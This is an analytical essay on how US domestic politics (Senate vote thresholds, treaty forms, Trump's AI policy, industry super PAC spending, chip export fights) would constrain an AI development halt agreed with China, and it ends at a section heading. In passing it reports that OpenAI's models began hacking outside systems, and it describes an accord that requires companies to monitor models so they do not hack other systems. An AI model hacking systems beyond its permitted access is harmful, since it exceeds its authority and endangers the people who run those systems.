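# US Domestic Politics as a Constraint on AI Limits with China

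## Who in Washington would have to agree to AI limits with China

Companies in the United States and China are building increasingly capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some aim to build *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the term doesn't always have this strict meaning in US government texts.) Some scientists, legislators and company heads believe people could lose control of such systems. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the companies' project to Russian roulette.

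Proposals to limit the most advanced AI often take the form of an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because if one country stopped alone, the other could carry on. The two governments took a small step in November 2024 by agreeing in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Going further needs consent in both capitals. In Washington, a president has to want the deal, the Senate or the whole Congress may have to approve it, private companies have to obey it, and the next president has to keep it.

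### What a halt would require

The most demanding limit under discussion is a *halt*, a binding and verified stop to the development of more capable general AI. Existing systems and narrow ones, such as a program that reads X-rays, would stay in use. The United States would have to forbid companies to start *training runs*, the long computations that produce a new model, above an agreed size. Anyone with enough of the specialised chips used for these runs could train a model in secret, so the government would need to know where the chips are, and owners would have to report their stocks and sales. Foreign inspectors would need some access to American data centres. China would take on the same obligations, and Washington would have to accept Chinese chip declarations and inspections of Chinese sites as good enough, despite some remaining doubt about undeclared sites.

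A bill already in Congress would cover much of the domestic part of a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release any still in the laboratory. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. People who recklessly broke certain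 provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions went to committee and neither has become law. Even if one did, it would not bind laboratories in China.

### Bargaining at two tables

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a *two-level game*. At Level I, negotiators for two governments work out a tentative text. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents at home decide whether to accept it. They must accept or reject the text as written, because any change reopens the talks with the other side. Putnam called the set of all texts that would pass at home the *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

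Suppose Washington and Beijing have settled everything except the number of inspections a year. The Senate would approve any treaty with at least 20, and the Chinese leadership would accept up to 30, so any number from 20 to 30 is a possible deal. Now suppose the Senate's voting rule becomes stricter, so that approval depends on a more sceptical senator who wants at least 25. The possible deals shrink to the range from 25 to 30, which helps the Americans because their negotiator can truthfully tell the Chinese that fewer inspections would never pass. But if that senator wants 40, no deal is possible. Putnam's real example of a strict voting rule helping negotiators is the Panama Canal treaty of the 1970s, when the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the text had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

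Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to work. Constituents in his sense include agencies, interest groups and public opinion as well as legislators. For AI, they would include the laboratories, the chip makers and the Commerce and Defense Departments.

Putnam's theory also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which a leader promises in good faith but can't get the promise through at home. Debates about an AI agreement tend to focus on Chinese cheating, but a Chinese negotiator has just as much reason to ask whether an American president can deliver on a promise. Putnam thought the American separation of powers made foreign governments warier of dealing with the United States for this reason.

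The range of agreements Beijing could accept may also be narrow. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap. Four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the paper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to *export controls*, the American rules that limit sales of AI chips and other technology abroad.

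Much depends on what senators think will happen without a deal. Putnam argued that the less constituents fear "no agreement", the smaller the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. He expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to be hard to satisfy. A senator who believes American companies will reach superintelligence first and control it has little reason to fear failed talks, while one who believes nobody will control it will accept weaker inspections to avoid that outcome. These two could agree on every fact about China and still vote differently, so the debate over a deal is largely about how dangerous the technology is.

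Arms control, the usual comparison, is an imperfect one. Putnam classed the strategic arms talks of the Cold War as a conflict in which nearly everyone at home wants more concessions from the rival and disagrees only on how far to risk failure to get them. The more concessions the negotiator wins, the easier the vote at home. With AI, winning strict inspection may not make the vote easier. A clause that lets inspectors into Chinese data centres also lets them into American ones, so it can reassure a senator about Chinese cheating while alarming the same senator about the theft of American secrets.

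Putnam saw an advantage in a divided country. In one of his examples, which assumes a simple majority is enough, 45 percent of constituents will accept deal A but not deal B, another 45 percent will accept B but not A, and the remaining 10 percent prefer either to nothing. Each deal then has 55 percent support, so the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other side will sign. The same could hold for an AI agreement if A had intrusive inspection and B had light inspection. But both deals would fail under a two-thirds rule, so the legal form of an agreement matters a good deal.

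### Treaty, executive agreement or promise

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, distinguishes the forms an American commitment to another country can take.

An *Article II treaty*, named after the article of the Constitution that provides for it, is a binding international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Even then, the president may decide not to ratify, as Arthur Rynearson explains in an interview on the U.S. Senate's website. The Senate may also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. If a condition changes U.S. obligations under the treaty, the other government has to agree to the change, so the negotiator must return to what Putnam calls Level I.

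An *executive agreement* is also binding under international law, but the president makes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The president may act on his own authority, or both houses of Congress may approve the agreement by passing an ordinary law, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement. Most American commitments abroad are not treaties. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran raised the legal question of how far a president may go without a treaty on a major issue, and limits on AI would raise it too.

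A *political commitment*, which Mulligan calls a non-binding instrument, is a promise between governments that has no legal force, such as a summit statement. It can carry moral and political weight but cannot change American law.

None of the three would be enough to stop an American company. A treaty binds the United States as a state, and many treaty provisions are *non-self-executing*: they hold under international law, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A halt would need penalties for violators, an office to license or refuse training runs, a duty to report chips, and money for inspectors. These would require a statute of the kind that Sanders and Casar have proposed. A president who signed a halt would therefore also need a law, which has to pass the House, even though the House has no vote on treaties. If Congress failed to pass it,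 the United States would be in breach of its promise while its companies broke no American law, a case of involuntary defection.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The outgoing Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). From 3 January 2027, Democrats and the independents who sit with them will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. In the House, Democrats had won at least 259 of 435 seats, a gain of 45, with three races still open when The Korea Times published *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*.

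A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. An ordinary bill needs a simple majority, but senators can hold it up with a *filibuster*, a refusal to let debate end, which takes 60 votes to overcome. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 votes in a full Senate and 290 in a full House. If every Democrat voted in favour, the number of Republicans needed would be as follows.

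| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed before 3 January 2027 | Republicans needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| Ending a filibuster on a bill | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto, Senate | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto, House | 290 | 76 | 31 |

The House figure falls to 28 if Democrats win all three open seats. The two-thirds rules count only members present, so absences slightly reduce the number of votes needed. With 95 senators present, 64 votes are enough to approve a treaty.

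The election has made a treaty much less remote. It would now need eleven Republican senators, a quarter of the party's members in the new Senate, down from twenty, or more than a third, in the old one. Approving a halt as a congressional-executive agreement would make a bigger difference. The president could put the approval and the rules for companies into one bill, which would need only four Republican senators, a House majority that his opponents could not block, and his signature.

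The eleven and four Republican votes are minimums, because every Democrat who votes no raises each by one. Seventeen Democratic senators signed a letter in September asking Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). That is well short of the 47 in the caucus before the election and the 56 after it. The newcomers include moderates from Republican-leaning states, such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas. They were elected in a campaign mostly about the cost of living and corruption, so they have no mandate from voters on China.

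On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York, their leader for nearly a decade, to lead them in the new Congress. He beat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot. Two senators were absent and four voted for people who were not running, according to The New Republic's *Schumer Wins Senate Leader Despite Voters Demanding Change*. As majority leader, Schumer will have the most say over what reaches the Senate floor and when, so he could bring an AI agreement to a vote or delay it. The contest probably changed little on AI. Van Hollen had supported Colorado Senator John Hickenlooper's idea of a separate committee on AI, and NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) quotes him as expecting no big disagreement with Schumer over the first hundred days. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Schumer's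 spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation on AI's serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". A senator can vote for audits and incident reports on those terms, but would find it much harder to justify a halt.

The Supreme Court has held that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties, as Mulligan notes, so even 67 senators and 290 representatives who wanted limits with China could only ask the president to seek them. Until January 2029 that president is Donald Trump. He has encouraged the industry to police itself, and before the election he said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats took Congress, though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. With enough Republican votes, Congress could impose limits on American companies over his objection, but it could not negotiate limits on Chinese companies without him.

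### Who would vote no

Senators who distrust China, senators who oppose any limit on AI, and senators who oppose the sitting president may all vote against the same agreement. A concession that satisfies one group may not win over the others.

Distrust of China is common in both parties. When the administration planned AI talks with Beijing in the spring of 2026, Semafor's *Debatable* asked three senators about the plan. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted a dialogue that could lead to some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Three senators are too few to generalize from, and a dialogue is a much smaller step than a halt, but their views did not divide by party.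 *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat in the House, argued after the election that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents in its systems any more than Americans want them in theirs. His argument relies on shared interest, which does not require trust.

Opponents who distrust China can in principle be won over, because they doubt that it would comply. Better *verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, answers at least part of that doubt. So does assurance from a colleague with access to the intelligence that the checks would work.

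Another group opposes any limit on AI. The Standard describes an executive order of Trump's that rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licences before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. According to AP, the president regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market. Even perfect inspection of Chinese data centres would not win this group over, because they object to restrictions on American ones. Many of them cite China as their reason, which makes them hard to tell apart from the first group in a debate. A verified Chinese halt would reveal the difference, because it should reassure a senator who mainly fears losing the race to Beijing but not one who wants the technology for its own benefits or for the sake of the companies that sell it.

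Blumenthal distrusts Beijing but does not share the objection to regulating American companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. He would probably vote for a law that binds American companies, but his support for an agreement with China is doubtful.

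Resistance to limits held up even domestic rules through the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus and opposition from Trump. Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators would introduce a joint bill before the election. In a September AP-NORC poll, however, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, who has a professional interest in the outcome, expects the "let it rip" position to collapse suddenly. Putnam found that public attention often works against agreements, because it brings in people who think they would lose little without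 one. People who think AI is developing too fast also may not support an agreement with Xi Jinping.

Some opposition to an agreement would come from the president's opponents and have little to do with its text. If Trump made the deal, these opponents would be Democrats. They plan to investigate his administration and his family's wealth, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, has not ruled out a third impeachment. Some would hesitate to give him a historic achievement, even one they had asked for. The seventeen senators' letter is evidence against that worry, since they urged Trump himself to seek the agreement, but signing a letter is easier than voting for a deal. If a Democratic president made the same deal after 2028, the opponents would be Republicans, and their opposition to the president would add to any distrust of China and dislike of regulation already in their party.

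The same agreement could therefore face different odds under different presidents. Trump could hope to bring Republicans along but would need Democrats to set aside their opposition to him. A Democratic president would start with more allies who favor regulation but would need at least eleven Republican votes for a treaty if the Senate still looked as it will in January. A few Republicans have moved partway toward supporting limits. Ted Cruz of Texas, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, said in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk". Hawley wants a vote on a domestic bill, and Lankford has spoken in favor of talks with Beijing. All three positions fall well short of supporting a halt.

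## The "win the AI race" policy and the industry behind it

Any agreement with China would start with a president who wants one, and Donald Trump committed the government to the opposite course in the first week of his second term. On 23 January 2025 he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that a later president can cancel with another order. It does not mention China, but it made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three White House advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. It also required agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump had already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of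 the new policy.

Vice President JD Vance took the policy abroad less than three weeks later. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to surveil people and censor speech, and some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their militaries, according to the media archive Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He named no country in that passage. He also cautioned other governments against coordinating with such adversaries on AI, according to Stancy (2025), in *'Deregulatory flavor'*. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit. The signatories included China but not the United States, as the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Negotiators would find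 it hard to meet Vance's objection with better terms, because he objects to the partner.

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) compares the AI contest to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the military and economic benefits. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to press bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 for rules that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, is to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.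 The plan also tells Commerce to tighten export controls on chips and on the parts of chipmaking machines.

Rubio, who is also secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) statement issued with the plan. The State Department would normally handle talks on an agreement with Beijing.

Legislators in 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Jacobs (2025), in *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that began a campaign for *preemption*, in which federal rules override state ones. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Signals Federal Preemption Strategy For State Laws*, the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose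 only job is to contest state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the offending laws and to set conditions under which states could lose federal broadband money. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law to replace the state ones, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects. About $21 billion was at stake for the states, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), which also reported that the task force had opened on time in January but had not yet sued anyone.

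By then China had become a general argument against domestic rules. Jacobs reports that the administration defended the December order by arguing that a patchwork of state laws endangered the American lead over China. Trump had made the same argument about copyright when he launched the Action Plan. He dismissed the idea that AI companies should pay for every book and article their models learn from, because "China's not doing it" (quoted in Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*).

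All of this is executive policy, so Trump could drop it without asking Congress. Neither the January order nor the plan's chapter on diplomacy rules out a two-country agreement with Beijing. The plan criticises international organisations for burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. But because the administration treats every limit on AI as helping China, its officials have little reason to design one.

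### Self-policing and a new name

Trump responded to a run of AI safety failures in the summer of 2026 with a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

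The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company monitors its models during training and use and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord names no common auditor or shared testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

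None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how much computing power may go into it. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still build superintelligence. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but the steps in question are the audits, so codifying them would not add a limit. Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed and told reporters that it was "a start".

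The same day, Trump ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. He also asked Congress to put the new name into law. This could complicate a halt, because if "super intelligence" officially means any AI, a treaty banning superintelligence would on its face also ban software that reads X-rays or filters spam. Drafters would have to define the banned systems by their abilities or by the size of their training runs, and opponents could still tell voters that the treaty banned "super intelligence," the president's own term for AI.

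Trump promised that day never to "stifle" the technology. Three days earlier he had said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton's intelligence post at least gives him access to what the agencies know about Chinese AI, which anyone judging a deal would need.

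At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that his government opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. China's Foreign Ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's objection to global rules might not apply to a bilateral agreement, but his objection to control would, since inspectors and training licences would control American companies far more tightly than anything the United Nations has proposed.

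### What the industry's money bought

Part of the industry pays to keep this policy in place. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. It wants a single, light federal framework in place of state laws. Its biggest named donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter rules. Half of Public First's donations came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which is also the source for Public First's total receipts below. The other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

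| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $140 million in commitments | $80 million raised |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future advertised more funding than the $50.3 million its main committee had raised directly, according to an election filing cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

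The win counts don't measure influence very well either. Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no record on AI, and most of its riskier bets failed. It and an allied committee spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost, despite each receiving more than $500,000 in help from the network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and will now sit in the House.

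Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network lost support from two donors as a result. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. Both networks then mostly withdrew. An Intercept analysis of election filings, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

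China played a smaller part in this campaign than in the White House's documents. Zac Moffatt, who helps run Leading the Future, explained its choices to Fox News in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* by talking about "pro-innovation candidates" and a national framework. The same story includes the claim that guardrails would cede growth to China, but as a general criticism of the candidates the group opposes. In a September statement, Moffatt talked of "leading the world in AI" without naming a rival. The two networks mainly disagreed over whether Washington or the states should write the rules, which has little to do with China.

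Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, thinks Republicans who did run on the race with China got little from it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes her as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". One lobbyist's opinion the week after a heavy defeat is weak evidence, but the exit polls are consistent with it. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI will do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

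That anger is mostly about things a halt would not fix. HR NEWS attributes much of the backlash against data centres to electric bills, and 43 cities voted to restrict the buildings. Voters can oppose a local data centre without having a view on foreign inspectors. Still, their anger weakens the threat that gave Leading the Future its power. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending.

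But the industry does not need to win elections to stop a law. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, reminded its opponents that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democratic caucus will have. The network has also courted Democrats, and any it wins over would widen that gap. Its top three beneficiaries in the spring were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

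### The companies that want a slower pace

Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing work on the most capable models. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

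Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps, the evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. That is the step a company can take without losing ground to its competitors. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so one that sincerely wants a slower pace has good reason to want a law or a treaty. A binding limit would hold Meta to the same speed as Anthropic, and an agreement with Beijing would do the same for the Chinese laboratories. By this reasoning, the safety-minded companies ought to be the natural lobby for a deal with China.

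Their conduct so far doesn't show that they would be. The accord they signed 17 days after the essay includes the evaluators but not the pacing. Zuckerberg praised it as "a significant positive step", which suggests that it required little of a company that saw no need to slow down. Anthropic's money went to candidates who favour transparency rules, safety standards and state laws, and NDTV Profit describes both funding networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". OpenAI is divided. Its chief executive endorsed pacing, while its president financed the network that fights regulation until employees made him stop. On the day of the accord, the company launched a set of products meant to make AI more independent, while The New York Times reported that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

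Pacing also differs from a halt, because a company that paces itself still expects to build the next model, later and with more testing. Anthropic's draft share prospectus, as Basu describes it, lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both statements can be honest, but it is hard to see how the company reaches that valuation under an agreement that stops it from building more capable systems.

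A halt would cost AI developers less than it first seems, because they could keep selling their existing models. It might even benefit whichever laboratory is ahead when it starts, since no rival could overtake it with a better general model. Nvidia would not have that protection, because it sells the chips for the next round of training runs. Under a halt, it would lose many of its sales and have to report the rest. A company like Anthropic might therefore support a bilateral limit on pace, perhaps a cap on the size of training runs that rises each year once the safety tests are done. Nothing its leaders have signed or funded suggests that they would lobby for a full halt.

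### What a reversal would cost a president

A president who signed an agreement with China to limit AI would have to abandon the "win the AI race" policy while facing the people who wrote it, paid for it and work under it.

Most obviously, a halt would embarrass Trump, who would have to explain why he had stopped a race that he had spent two years telling Americans to win. He has changed course before, however, with little political damage. The Action Plan of July 2025 called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of national security. By December, Jacobs was listing orders that eased export restrictions on advanced processors, a change Nvidia had lobbied for, as part of the same campaign to help the industry. With the accord, a president who came to office promising to clear away barriers took credit for outside auditors, and Sacks presented it as proof of Trump's leadership.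 This suggests that Trump could describe almost any change as a continuation. But these were changes the companies already wanted or were willing to accept. A halt would be the first that they had to obey at a loss. A successor from the other party would avoid the embarrassment, because the record would be Trump's.

Trump's coalition is also divided over AI. Technology investors want light rules, while populists such as Senator Josh Hawley want binding ones. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to Miller and colleagues. Musk spent more than $445 million. A Republican president who signed a halt would put much of that money at risk.

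Byron Donalds, a Republican, crossed these donors and still won his race for governor of Florida, in a year when Republicans lost races they had thought safe. He came out for state AI rules that the funders of Leading the Future oppose, after the network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for his campaign. His win is limited evidence that a president could do the same, because the donors had already paid for the advertisements, and a governor who regulates chatbots threatens their business much less than a president who freezes it. Trump can't run again, so the loss of donors would fall on the next Republican nominee, who might promise to leave the agreement to get them back.

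Investors would be harder to reassure, because AI companies' valuations depend on the expectation of better models. The closest test of how they would react to a halt is OpenAI's decision in September to delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the same week it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. So a delay on safety grounds did not deter investors, at least for one company and for a few days. But those investors were still buying a share in future models, which a halt would block for as long as it lasted.

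A president might want to use public money to compensate AI companies for a ban, but that would face opposition in the new House. On 29 October progressive members introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. Compensation for a ban is different from a bailout after a crash, but the argument against paying billionaires would be much the same.

The agencies have changed direction quickly before. Trump's January 2025 order made them undo Biden's policy, and the replacement plan was ready in six months. But removing rules is easier than imposing a halt. The task force on state laws only had to challenge existing laws, and although it was set up within 30 days, it still had not filed a lawsuit two months later. A halt would also need licensing officials and inspectors, most of whom don't yet work for the government.

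Some of the measures for winning the AI race would also help verify an agreement with China. Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department is to explore location checks on advanced chips and expand monitoring of where exported chips end up. Intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and CAISI is to test American models with the companies that build them. The chip measures are meant to keep American hardware out of China. With a different instruction, the same officials could help find undeclared chips and check a Chinese declaration against other evidence. The plan did not provide for Chinese inspectors to visit American sites, which would be the American half of the bargain.

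The speed of the 2025 reversal would also worry Beijing. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. If a president imposed a halt by executive order alone, the next president could end it just as fast, and American companies could start training again while China was still deciding whether the agreement held.

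## AI chip exports to China and the hawks in Congress

Trump can change most of his AI policy on his own, but Congress is close to taking away his control over AI chip sales to China. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to limit the chips he lets American companies sell there. The leaders of this effort are *China hawks*, politicians who put countering Beijing ahead of gains from dealing with it. Many of them would vote on any AI agreement.

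AI chips are processors that companies link together by the thousand to train and run large models. Nvidia, a California company, dominates the market, and AMD is its main American rival. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee BIS.

A third body, the House Select Committee on China, does much of the campaigning. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. It can investigate and hold hearings but can't send a bill to the floor, so its members work through the Foreign Affairs Committee. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs it, and Ro Khanna of California is its senior Democrat. The House must renew the committee every two years, so the new Democratic majority will decide in January whether it continues.

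### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay just within President Biden's limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale by requiring a licence. It relented in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Moolenaar objected that the payments would give Washington a reason to license sales that strengthen Chinese AI.

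Congress responded with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before any went to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it, and the Senate included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to do it.

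In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared the H200, a much stronger chip, for sale to China, with a 25 percent fee for the government. Under a Commerce Department rule in January, BIS began reviewing such licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Between December and May companies applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved about 879,000.

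Trump was criticized for allowing H200 sales to China, but hardly any of the chips arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, and none had received one. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. Some of the shortfall may have been Beijing's choice, since Chinese regulators had urged companies to avoid the H20 the year before.

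Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the approvals public on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) emphasised approvals for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent. Four companies on that list account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent.

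Mast had already introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the H200 decision. In January his committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

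### Renting instead of buying

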